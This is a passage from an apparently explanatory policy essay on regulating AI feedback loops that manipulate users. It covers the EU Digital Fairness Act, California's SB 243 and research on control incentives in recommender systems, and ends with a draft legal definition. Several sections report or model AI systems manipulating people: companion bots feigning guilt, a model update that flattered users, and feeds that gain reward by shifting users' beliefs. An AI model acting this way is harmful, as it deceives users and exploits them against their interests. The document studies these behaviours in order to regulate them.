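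In the public consultation that followed, which ran from July to October 2025, 72 per cent of respondents wanted new binding rules on dark patterns and 70 per cent wanted them on addictive design, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. But only 27 per cent wanted binding rules on digital contracts, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital Fairness Act*. Among those who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted consumers to opt in to such features, Domínguez de Olazábal reports. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't show what Europeans in general want.

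The impact assessment considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. The Commission rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and spoil consumers' experience. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, described the proposal's aim as "more choice and control for consumers", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

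The point about consumers' experience has some merit. A person who is cooking dinner may be glad when the next episode starts by itself, and a language learner may want a streak to keep them studying through a dull week. But both could have what they wanted under either rule by changing a setting at most once. The rules lead to different outcomes for people who never change it. Suppose that one user in ten changes whatever setting they start with. Then 90 per cent would have autoplay if it were on by default with an off switch, compared with 10 per cent if it were off by default. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but a default matters whenever many people leave it alone.

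The two rules would also give companies different incentives. If autoplay were off by default, a video service would want to tell users about the setting and make it easy to find, but if it were on, the service would gain when users did not know how to stop it. The anti-circumvention rule and the ban on repeated attempts to reverse a user's decision would limit the worst behaviour, but somebody would have to enforce them. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the likely result to cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules.

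The concern about business models is harder to accept, because the proposal treats the revenue as partly the product of compulsive use. The impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. The Commission has also accepted off-by-default settings elsewhere. Its existing guidance on protecting minors online, which Osborne Clarke summarises, recommends disabling streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default for children. The Digital Fairness Act would turn off in-game currencies by default for minors until a parent approved them.

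An off switch is also easier to design for a video player than for a companion app. With autoplay off, the next video doesn't start. It is less clear what remains of a companion app when a user switches off the simulated relationship. The bot could stop claiming to miss the user, lose its name and memories, or merely adopt a cooler tone, and the company could choose whichever change reduced engagement least.

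The switch might even help companies defend manipulative features. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that some features covered by Article 17 could already be unlawful as manipulative interfaces or unfair practices, whether or not users can turn them off. She wants the text to make this clear, to rule out that defence.

### Fines and timetable

Enforcement is one reason for the change from a directive to a regulation. National authorities now enforce consumer law, but the European Commission wants to take on the largest cases itself, which it can do only under rules that apply directly. A companion proposal on cooperation between consumer authorities would set out the procedure.

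The Commission would handle "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current cooperation rules, these are practices that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. French authorities would still handle an app popular only in France.

In its own cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the member states concerned, or €2 million where no turnover figures are available. The Commission could therefore fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion up to €60 million. If €200 million of that turnover came from the member states concerned, the national maximum could be as low as €8 million. The Commission's 6 per cent ceiling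 is slightly below the AI Act's 7 per cent.

The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this short for a law that requires companies to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet, but it may seem long to users. When the Commission was still planning its proposal for the end of 2026, the Danish MEP Christel Schaldemose warned that new protections might not take effect for years, according to Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*. If negotiations took two years, companies would have until late 2029.

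### Companion chatbots in the American states

California's SB 243 originally restricted specific engagement features of companion chatbots, but legislators later removed most of those restrictions. The version Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater engagement, use or response rates. It would also have required regular third-party audits.

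Slot machines hold a player's attention with unpredictable rewards. A gambler who won on every tenth pull could walk away after each win, but one who might win on any pull has a reason to try again. A companion app could hold a user's attention the same way by occasionally sending an unusually affectionate message.

The final law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains none of these three requirements. Senator Josh Becker, who supported the bill, defended the amended version, saying it avoided pointless paperwork and demands that companies could not technically meet. The earlier wording did have real problems. A language model's replies vary, so some will please a user more than others, and an operator could hardly tell which counted as unpredictable rewards. A ban on encouraging use would also have covered a bot that reminded its user to practise a breathing exercise.

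The surviving provisions mostly concern disclosure and safety. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The definition of a companion chatbot excludes customer service bots, so these rules don't apply to the mattress company.

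New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires similar reminders for adults too. The man who chatted for four hours a night would see one notice at the start and another after three hours saying that the bot is not human, which he already knew.

On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which came closer to regulating the loop's target. It would have barred children's access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain conduct, including optimising for engagement at the expense of their safety guardrails. Newsom feared that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors' use of the chatbots.

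Washington State's HB 2225, from the 2026 session, returns to naming features and describes them more concretely than Padilla's first draft did. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors, such as excessive praise meant to foster attachment and feigned loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave. An investigator can test for feigned loneliness or guilt by opening an account, typing that she has to go, and reading the reply. The description fits the bot in the earlier case almost exactly, but HB 2225 would not have covered the man who used it because he was an adult.

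### The design nobody has listed

If the law bans one tactic, a feedback loop can switch to another, possibly with little loss of effect. Suppose a system has tested a thousand sales messages, and the best raises sales by 10 per cent, the next by 9.9 per cent, the one after that by 9.8 per cent, and so on. If a regulator bans the best five, the company can use the sixth and still raise sales by 9.5 per cent. More generally, if *e*₁ is the effect of the best tactic and *e*ₖ₊₁ is the effect of the best one left after a ban on the top *k*, the ban reduces the effect by only *e*₁ − *e*ₖ₊₁.

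How much a ban on one design feature achieves depends on how well the remaining techniques work compared with the banned one. If a false deadline raised sales by 10 per cent and nothing else raised them by more than 3 per cent, banning false deadlines would remove most of the gain. Something like this may be true of a checkout page, which has only a few buttons and boxes and a limited number of ways to arrange them. It is less likely to be true of a chatbot, which can phrase an appeal in countless ways and choose a different one for each person.

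A chatbot also has very little interface to inspect. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users added no button or timer to the text box. Article 10 might be worded broadly enough to cover a model's replies as part of how a company operates its interface, but no court has yet had to decide. Even if it does, an inspector sees only the replies her own account receives. If the mattress chatbot pressures only shoppers who have hesitated twice, she needs to know that to test for it.

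If a user turns off autoplay and endless scrolling in a video feed, the recommender still learns which videos make people tap "next", and it may start to recommend more that end on a cliffhanger. Article 29 might not prevent this, because the switch works as the law requires and the company has only continued to recommend what people watch.

Supporters of this approach do not expect a list of banned features to be enough. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, so they want a stronger general clause as well as a longer blacklist, to address causes as well as symptoms. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), BEUC supports the Commission's proposal because it would set clearer guardrails.

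The general clause and the blacklist would work in sequence. When a new design appears, an authority brings a first case under the general ban on interfaces likely to manipulate consumers. That case is slow because the authority has to explain what the design does and why it is manipulative. If the case succeeds, the Commission can add the design to the blacklist. In later cases, an inspector only has to show that the design is present, without arguing again that it is manipulative.

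A list of banned designs works well for features that many companies copy, such as countdowns and streaks, but less well for a tactic that emerges from a feedback loop for one user and disappears a week later. A list entry has to describe something that recurs, and the delegated act will take months at best. Only the general clause could apply to such tactics. Its term "manipulate" is as vague as it is in the AI Act, and the clause has no harm threshold to narrow it.

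EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposes to reverse the burden of proof instead. Addictive design would be presumed unfair when it removes the cues that prompt people to stop or uses emotional profiling, and features that encourage people to spend time or money would be off by default. Emotional profiling is a way of sensing a user's reactions, so the presumption would cover part of the feedback loop itself, and the law would not have to list every tactic the loop discovers. A company could presumably rebut it with evidence that its feature did not exploit anyone. In many cases the company would have that evidence or could produce it, because it runs the A/B tests.

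## The case against a ban

Most of the recent criticism concerns the EU's Digital Fairness Act, which is much milder than a ban on control loops. Several of the critics' arguments apply more strongly to such a ban, but one hardly applies.

### Loops that nobody minds

Taken literally, a ban on adjusting to people's reactions would prohibit conversation, since anyone who listens adjusts what they say next. It would also prohibit products that people use because they want to change. For example, a therapy app may ask a depressed user to rate their mood, suggest an exercise, ask again a week later and try a different exercise if the score hasn't improved. Few people would want to outlaw such an app, even though it runs a complete control loop.

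A carelessly worded ban on adapting to a person's gaze would also cover some aids for disabled people. Somebody who can't use their hands may type with an eye tracker that learns which words they tend to choose. The tracker isn't a control loop, because it isn't designed to change what its user wants.

Jordan Reynolds, the forum commenter who argued that a closed loop needs an evaluation against an objective, also listed machines that a general limit on closed-loop AI would affect. Most advanced process plants use model predictive control, in which software forecasts how a change to a valve or heater will affect the product and picks the change that brings it closest to the target. Some of these systems have included neural networks since the mid-1990s. Self-driving cars and advanced heating systems are also closed loops.

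A law could exempt factories by covering only feedback loops around people, but it could still ban the drowsiness warning systems that EU law requires in new cars. These systems sense a driver's state and act to change it, towards a target that the driver didn't choose.

Even a ban on one narrow practice can cover too much. CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a statement from the European arm of a trade association for technology companies, objects that the proposed ban on repeatedly prompting users to reconsider a choice could prohibit reminders to switch on multi-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone), read security warnings or review privacy settings. An exemption for security reminders would solve most of this. Privacy reminders are harder to exempt, because a company that keeps asking users to "review" their settings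 may want them to accept more tracking. The exemption would have to be limited to prompts towards the more protective setting.

The cost of overbreadth depends on how many useful loops a ban removes along with the harmful ones. Suppose that a share *q* of the banned loops do harm worth *H* on average, while the rest do good worth *B*. The ban does more good than harm only if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*.

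If one banned loop in ten is harmful, the average harm must be more than nine times the average benefit.

The natural reply is to ban fewer loops. Rosenberg's 2023 wording covers only loops meant to persuade, which exempts the tutor and raises *q*, though it is unclear whether a statute can express that purpose precisely. Reynolds suggests starting from the limits control engineers already place on how fast, how far and in which direction a system may adjust. A comparable rule might let a sales chatbot make one new argument after a shopper says no, then require it to stop.

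### Is addictive design a real category?

The day after the European Commission published its proposal, Patrick Grady, head of European tech at ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, called addictive design a "made-up category". He argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows the listed features cause addiction, and that the Commission confuses addiction with attention. He also objected to defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use, because books and television could then count as addictive too. He expects enforcement to be arbitrary as a result.

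Grady is right about the diagnosis. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases lists gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but not social media addiction. But it defines gaming disorder partly by impaired control and by continuing despite harm, without setting a number of hours. Compulsive use can therefore be defined without first calling the product addictive.

Two common replies to the ITIF argument are weak. One is that EU law already uses the concept of behavioural addiction. According to DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026), the preamble to the Digital Services Act mentions interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", but legislators' use of the term isn't clinical evidence. The other reply is that researchers can identify the features. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, presented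 a study that counted at least 40 design elements promoting addiction on each platform examined. The count assumes that these elements promote addiction, which Grady disputes.

A better reply is that consumer law doesn't need a diagnosis. A false countdown is unfair whether or not anyone is ill, and an inspector can check whether a video service has autoplay without examining its viewers. Grady's criticism applies more strongly to the Commission's power to add features to the list, because the Commission would have to decide whether a new feature encourages excessive use. It could make that decision less arbitrary by comparing how long people use a product with how long they wanted to use it. Under this test, a novel that keeps a contented reader up all night would not count as addictive.

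This argument hardly applies to a ban on control loops, which would not need to mention addiction. A printed novel can't detect that its reader is losing interest and rewrite the next chapter. Television is closer, because broadcasters use ratings to decide which series to continue, but that is a slow outer loop. Grady's examples are therefore a reason to define the banned conduct by how a system works instead of by how much people use it.

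### What existing law already covers

CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, told the European Commission that existing laws already cover the problems the Digital Fairness Act is meant to solve. It listed six such laws, including the GDPR, the AI Act and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. EuroISPA's *Joint industry statement on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), which several other trade associations signed, similarly asked for the current rules to be clarified and simplified.

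The more interesting version of this argument is that if authorities can't enforce the rules they have, they may not enforce a new one either. CCIA complains that authorities have yet to enforce the current rules consistently across the EU. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), another technology trade association, wants national authorities to have more money, staff and technical tools, along with EU guidance on addictive design.

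Some scholars who favour regulation agree with part of the case against a ban. In *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, Esposito and Ferreira (2025) argue that the existing directive should already prohibit what they call hyper-engaging dark patterns, either as undue influence or under its general clause.

Existing law covers many of the worst cases. Consumer law covers the mattress chatbot's false deadline, fraud law may cover deliberate lies, and the GDPR limits what the company can do with a stored profile. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm, so the man whose companion bot may have made him depressed could bring a claim. In technically complex cases, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm if the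 claimant shows that this is likely. That might not help him if the chance that it did were only 25 per cent, as in the earlier example.

This argument is hardest to defend for the mattress chatbot that never lies but picks the true message most likely to sell to each shopper. Nobody is injured, and the chatbot need not keep a profile, so existing law would mostly allow it. A sceptic can reply that the law should allow it, because the chatbot does nothing wrong. The two sides then disagree about whether the loop is wrong without a lie or an injury, and a survey of existing statutes can't settle that.

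The evidence favours reform on the simpler question of whether consumer law is working. The European Commission's review found that the law had only partially achieved its aims and that harmful online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, according to Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems*. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission found the rules neither clear nor effective enough on designs that induce digital addiction. *Geplante EU-Regeln für gerechte digitale Märkte* (Hutmacher, Naderer and colleagues, 2026) also points to relevant gaps that the new law could close.

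The reformers' best answer to the point about enforcement is that clearer rules take less work to enforce. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, warns of years of litigation over whether a harm was "significant" and argues that clear bans are easier to follow and enforce. As an invented example, suppose an authority has 1,000 working days a year for such cases. It can finish ten cases under a general clause if each takes 100 days, or 200 cases about a listed practice if each takes five. Asking for enforcement before new rules can therefore be a false choice, because new rules may speed up enforcement. This supports a ban on control loops only if a loop is easy to prove, and a hidden target may take longer to prove than a misleading message.

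### Adults who like the product

A rule is paternalistic if it overrides people's choices for their own good. Many adults enjoy products that adapt to them, and a regulator that bans those products replaces their judgement about how to spend their time with its own. CCIA Europe (2025) asked the European Commission to recognise the value of personalisation to consumers. According to MLex's *Tech body criticizes planned EU law as survey shows consumers back personalization* (2025), CCIA commissioned a survey of 10,500 consumers, and more than 70 per cent said that personalisation saved them time.

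That finding supports personalisation, but it is poor evidence in favour of a loop meant to increase time spent in an app. Someone may like the videos a feed picks for her and still wish she had stopped an hour earlier. Domínguez de Olazábal similarly argues that enjoying a service is weak evidence that people want companies to keep testing ways to hold them online longer than they intended.

The objection holds against parts of Rosenberg's proposal. The ban proposed in his January essay would cover the budgeting coach, even though its user has made a considered choice. A ban could avoid this by allowing any loop whose target an adult has chosen. It would still restrict companies, but it would take little freedom from a shopper who never asked a chatbot to keep persuading her until she bought a mattress.

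Li and colleagues point out that earlier rounds of a loop may influence later choices, which gives a reason to doubt a user's consent after six months with a companion bot. But parents, books and advertisements also influence choices, so a regulator who discounted every influenced choice could not respect any. A modest response would be to ask users to renew their consent from time to time and to make leaving easy.

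Verfassungsblog's *Specifying a Fourth Integrity* (2026), an essay on the EU's constitutional law, accepts consumer protection based on choice for adults but rejects it for children. A child can't meaningfully consent to a design that shapes the faculties she would need to consent as an adult. Kanellopoulou, the Commission official, also preferred user control to bans, except perhaps for minors, according to AK Europa.

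The objection that a ban is paternalistic is also weaker when a loop harms people other than its user. If a campaign uses a loop to spread false beliefs about an election, some of the harm falls on other voters, and free-speech law becomes the more important obstacle to a ban.

### Who pays

Complying with a law has fixed costs, such as legal advice and documentation, which fall more heavily on small firms. For example, a cost of €50,000 a year is 5 per cent of turnover for a web shop that earns €1 million, but 0.005 per cent for a platform that earns €1 billion. Large companies might therefore gain from a rule meant to restrain them.

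Davide Galli, president of the small-business association SMEunited (2026), criticizes the Digital Fairness Act on the grounds that a craftsperson with a web shop can't be expected to work through several overlapping sets of rules. He adds that honest small firms already lose business to traders, particularly from outside the EU, who ignore the law. *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*, from the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), points out that the proposal applies to any business selling to consumers online, not just Big Tech.

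Neither statement includes an estimate of the cost, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. A single regulation could also save firms money. The European Commission argued in its call for evidence that diverging national laws would raise costs for firms selling across borders, and the Swedish confederation accepts that a single regulation may reduce legal uncertainty.

A ban on control loops would cost a shop with an ordinary website almost nothing, since it has no loop to remove. But a shop that rents a sales chatbot can't see how the developer trained the model, so it has to rely on the developer's assurances, and it may prefer a large supplier whose assurances seem safer. The ban would reduce this problem if it made the developer responsible for the training and the shop responsible only for its own instructions.

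A ban could also reduce users' privacy. CCIA argues that the proposal's broader definition of vulnerability could force companies to monitor users to find out who is vulnerable, and so collect the data that a manipulative loop could use. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the articles on personalised advertising and pricing expressly do not oblige traders to process extra personal data to identify vulnerable users. This only partly answers the objection, because the broader definition also applies outside those two articles.

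Critics also fear that a ban would make products worse. It would make some worse, such as a tutor that could no longer adapt to a student's mistakes. But users' reactions are an unreliable measure of quality, as shown by the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

Companies have a commercial interest in these arguments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Addicted to the algorithm* (2026), published with the campaign group LobbyControl, accuses big technology companies of protecting their business models. That is a reason to check the companies' figures, but the objections about security reminders and small shops still need an answer.

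### What critics would accept instead

Few of these critics want no rules at all. ITIF comes closest, since in its statement it rejects the category of addictive design and proposes nothing in its place. CCIA, CIPL and DIGITALEUROPE oppose a new law but want authorities to enforce the current ones. EuroCommerce and two other retail associations would let legislators fill genuine gaps in the law, while SMEunited would place any new duties on the platforms and business models that create the risks.

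Civil-liberties groups share the industry's dislike of design rules, but their positions otherwise differ. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF)'s *Digital Fairness in the EU* (2026) calls for explicit bans on dark patterns "without resorting to design mandates". It also proposes restricting profiling and letting browsers and phones automatically signal that a user rejects tracking. Using a banner to override that signal would count as unfair. EFF opposes compulsory age checks because they expand surveillance. Its approach would remove much of the data that feedback loops use and leave users in control, but it would not stop a loop within a single conversation.

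California's SB 243 combines disclosure with liability, so it does not have to define a loop. It relies on users to protect themselves once they know they are talking to an AI, and on courts to decide afterwards what caused an injury.

The choice between these remedies and a ban depends on four questions:

1. **Definition.** Can a statute cover a loop that steers a shopper towards a sponsor's target without also covering the tutor and the therapy app? If not, the objection about overbreadth is decisive, and narrower rules on data or named features are safer.
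2. **Effect.** How much more does a loop change what people think and do than the same messages would without it? A small difference would make disclosure look adequate and a ban hard to justify.
3. **Verification.** Can an outsider establish what target a system is working towards? If only the company knows, a ban will mostly burden firms that were already willing to comply.
4. **Enforcement.** Can authorities stop the harmful cases with the laws they have, and would courts uphold a broader ban where it restricts speech?

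## Can a legal definition separate control from ordinary personalisation?

A ban on control loops has to leave ordinary personalisation alone, but personalisation has no agreed technical definition, according to *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025). Some researchers use the word for showing people relevant content, and others use it for adapting a language model to somebody's needs and character. Lawmakers therefore can't borrow a definition from computer science and ban whatever falls outside it.

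Looking at the data doesn't help much to separate control from personalisation because, as Li and colleagues point out, a remark that helps a chatbot give better advice can also reveal a point of vulnerability. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the problem from the algorithm's side, where the algorithm acted and a person then behaved in a certain way. That record doesn't show whether the person learned something useful or acquired a new taste.

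*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment with investment advice, shows how similar control and personalisation can look. Participants ranked several comparably good stocks, and an AI then argued for a recommendation that the researchers had assigned to it. When the AI related its argument to a participant's own circumstances, participants reconsidered their rankings more often and moved further towards the recommendation, even though the AI offered no new evidence and they did not find it more correct or trustworthy. If the AI had used the same circumstances to work out which stock suited each person, most people would call that good personalisation. The difference was that the researchers had assigned the recommendation, and a reader could not tell that from the advice alone.

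### Four aspects of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation by AI in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each could become a legal test, but all have problems.

A system has an **incentive** to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a feed rewarded for engagement could gain by drawing viewers into a long video series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it. An investigator can look for incentives in a company's documents without knowing what went on inside the model. But a system may never act on an incentive, and a language model can manipulate without one by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

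Requiring **intent** would excuse accidents, such as a system trying a harmful tactic once at random. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure this, but one approach the paper discusses is to check whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. For example, if countdown timers began to put shoppers off, a web page with a fixed timer would keep displaying it, while a loop optimising for sales would drop it. This test separates a loop from a fixed trick quite well, but it would also count a good tutor as having intent.

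**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The paper treats it as a likely requirement for manipulation, because somebody who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. It is hard to specify what people must know. They may not know how the system makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or even that it is running. Hardly anyone understands how a video feed works, so on a strict reading nearly every feed is covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

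A test based on **harm** requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and choosing that comparison is partly a political decision. If a feed's users would have become more left-wing without it, a court would have to decide whether keeping their views unchanged was a harm. The test would also bring back the threshold that narrows the AI Act's ban.

Dropping harm from the definition makes it too broad instead. Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues reply that a program which chooses the order of maths exercises is useful because it changes what pupils believe. People can also ask to be influenced in this way.

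A legal definition could instead depend on the means of influence, as in the European Commission's guidelines, which separate persuasion from manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar line. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) also do so in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, but concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames clients about their bodies, and a chatbot can do both in one sentence.

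### A path through the user

Of the four aspects, incentives have the most precise mathematics. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. For a feed that earns reward for clicks, a simplified diagram has two routes:

- posts shown → clicks
- posts shown → the user's opinions afterwards → clicks

In ordinary personalisation, a user clicks because a post suits the tastes they already have. But posts can also change the user in ways that lead them to click more. This gives the system a possible control incentive, meaning that it could raise its score by changing the user.

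Let *D* be the system's decision, *X* the user's opinions and *U* the score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on *X* exactly when its arrows lead from *D* through *X* to *U*. If no such path exists, the system can't raise its score by changing *X*. If there is a path, it can do so for some choices of the numbers that describe how the variables affect each other.

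Whether an incentive exists in a particular case depends on those numbers. The formal test considers a system that already acts as well as possible for its score. It then imagines that *X* alone takes the value that some other decision *d* would have given it, while everything else stays the same. There is a control incentive if this changes the expected score:

E[*U* with *X* as under *d*] ≠ E[*U*].

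The diagram is attractive as a legal test because it requires no proof of intent or injury, but it is too broad. A law that banned every path through a user's knowledge or beliefs would ban most chatbots. If a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, each answer can change what the user believes, which can change the rating. The ban would also cover a maths tutor, whose exercises change what the pupil knows and so change the test results.

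Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives. Drawing them also requires knowing what causes what, and experts hired by opposing sides might draw different diagrams. Carroll and colleagues add that the line between a person's beliefs and preferences is hard to draw.

### Ten rounds of clicks

An example with invented figures shows when a feed gains clicks by changing the user. Suppose the feed shows one item in each of ten rounds. Ordinary content gets an average of 0.6 clicks a round. Sensational content gets only 0.5 in the first round, but it makes the user want more of it, so it gets 0.9 in each later round.

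Over *n* rounds, ordinary content earns 0.6*n* clicks, while sensational content earns 0.5 + 0.9(*n* − 1).

| Rounds that count towards the score | Ordinary content | Sensational content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

A system scored only on the next click will show ordinary content, while one scored on all ten rounds will show sensational content and gain 2.6 clicks. Both use the same data, a record of what the user clicked, so a rule about data would apply equally to both.

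The two routes in the diagram account for the gain. On the direct route alone, with the user unchanged, sensational content would have earned 0.5 clicks per round, or 5.0 in all, which is 1.0 less than ordinary content. The change in the user adds 3.6 clicks, which more than makes up the loss.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. A system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first hates them and rates the experience −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure +100. If the system's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round, it scores highest over more than two rounds by converting him.

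The paper also proves a more general result for a user who can change once and can't change back. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any average the system could earn without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. The proof doesn't depend on whether the change is good for the user, so it applies both to learning algebra and to coming to believe a conspiracy theory.

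A law that forbade companies to reward systems over the long run could encourage clickbait. Suppose clickbait earns 0.7 clicks in the first round and then makes the user distrustful, so that each later round earns 0.4. A system rewarded only for the next click would choose it over ordinary content. Over ten rounds, though, clickbait earns a total of 4.3 clicks, fewer than ordinary content, so a system rewarded for the total would avoid it. According to the 2024 paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

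### Scoring the user as they were

A developer could instead let a system plan ahead without rewarding it for changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls this a path-specific objective. The developer first marks part of the world, such as political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that the right outcome is hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily do damage. The developer then rewards the system only for effects that don't come about through changes in that part.

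In the ten-round example, the developer would score every click as if the user still had their original tastes. Sensational content would then score 5.0 and ordinary content 6.0, so the system would have no incentive to cultivate the new taste. Everitt and colleagues suggest much the same remedy. They would reward a feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make.

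Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot with a path-specific objective goes the long way round, but takes the short path if the person falls into the river by accident.

The robot's behaviour matches the legal distinction surprisingly well. A feed with a path-specific objective would not give anyone a taste for conspiracy theories, but it would show them to a user who had picked up the taste from a friend. This personalisation without control can still be harmful. An example in the essay on the OECD site is a teenager who looks at posts about depression but doesn't want to become more depressed. A ban on control would not protect her from a feed that only gave her more of what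 she had looked at.

One obstacle to writing this objective into law is that somebody must decide which version of the user counts as the original. A feed that used a user's tastes at 15 as the baseline would still be recommending the same things when she was 25. The feed could instead use a forecast of how she would have developed without it, but nobody can observe that version of her.

For the same reason, experiments generally can't establish path-specific effects over more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues show that establishing them requires further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulation than with real people.

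Removing the incentive to control users also doesn't stop their tastes from changing. In a simulated feed with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a feed that chose articles at random caused some drift. A law against changing users' tastes would therefore prohibit a random feed, but a law that banned only control incentives would still allow tastes to change considerably.

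### How A/B tests restore the incentive

A company can also unintentionally reintroduce the control incentive. Suppose it trains several versions of a feed, each designed only to get the next click. By chance, one version shows more sensational content. The company tests all of them for a month and keeps the one whose users are most likely to return.

If the ten rounds represent that month, the sensational version gets fewer clicks on the first day (0.5 against 0.6) but more over the whole test (8.6 against 6.0). The feed's software optimised only for the next click, but the company took longer-term effects into account when it used the test to decide which version to keep.

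Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with a simulated news feed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Users' interests changed faster and further than without this selection. The simulation assumes that articles influence users, so it shows what selection can do under that assumption, not how strongly real feeds influence people.

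They also tried to remove the incentive by rotating recommenders among different groups of users, so that no recommender could benefit from changing its users. This worked in two very simple tests but failed in the news simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the simulation, rotation eventually led to more drift, apparently because it made the recommenders more accurate.

Companies judge feeds by whether people come back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test on Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, that measured how often people returned to images they had saved. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that weekly retention rose by 0.021 per cent in a test on a fifth of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed, which the researchers considered highly significant for a service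 of that size. Neither result shows that a feed changed anyone's tastes, because retention can also rise when a product becomes more useful.

Limiting tests to a few days wouldn't solve the problem. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are too rare and delayed to optimise directly. The researchers therefore studied people who went from being active on at most one day a week to at least three, and looked for behaviour on a single day that predicted this change, to use as a reward. A system trained on such a reward appears to optimise immediate behaviour, but its developer chose that behaviour because it predicts a lasting change in habits.

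*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates long-term effects from short experiments. The method is partly meant to catch changes that look good at first but drive users away, which is a reasonable goal for a company. A legal definition based only on what the software calculates would miss the incentive in all these cases. The definition also has to cover how the company chose the reward and the version it released.

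### A draft definition

The following wording is this reference's own illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. An operator runs a control loop around a user if its system:

1. senses the reactions of an identifiable person;
2. optimises its later behaviour towards that person on those reactions;
3. does so to reach a target concerning that person's beliefs, emotions or conduct; and
4. pursues a target that the person did not set.

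The closest existing wording is in Rosenberg's chapter on augmented reality, which suggests banning real-time feedback loops "in which AI agents work to optimize their persuasive impact". The draft drops "real-time", so it also covers loops that run through memory. It also replaces "persuasive impact", which would cover a stop-smoking coach, with a test of who set the target.

That question draws on *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. The paper distinguishes whoever sets a goal from the system that pursues it through sensing, decision-making and intervention. The first two elements of the draft describe the system, and the last concerns whose goal it serves.

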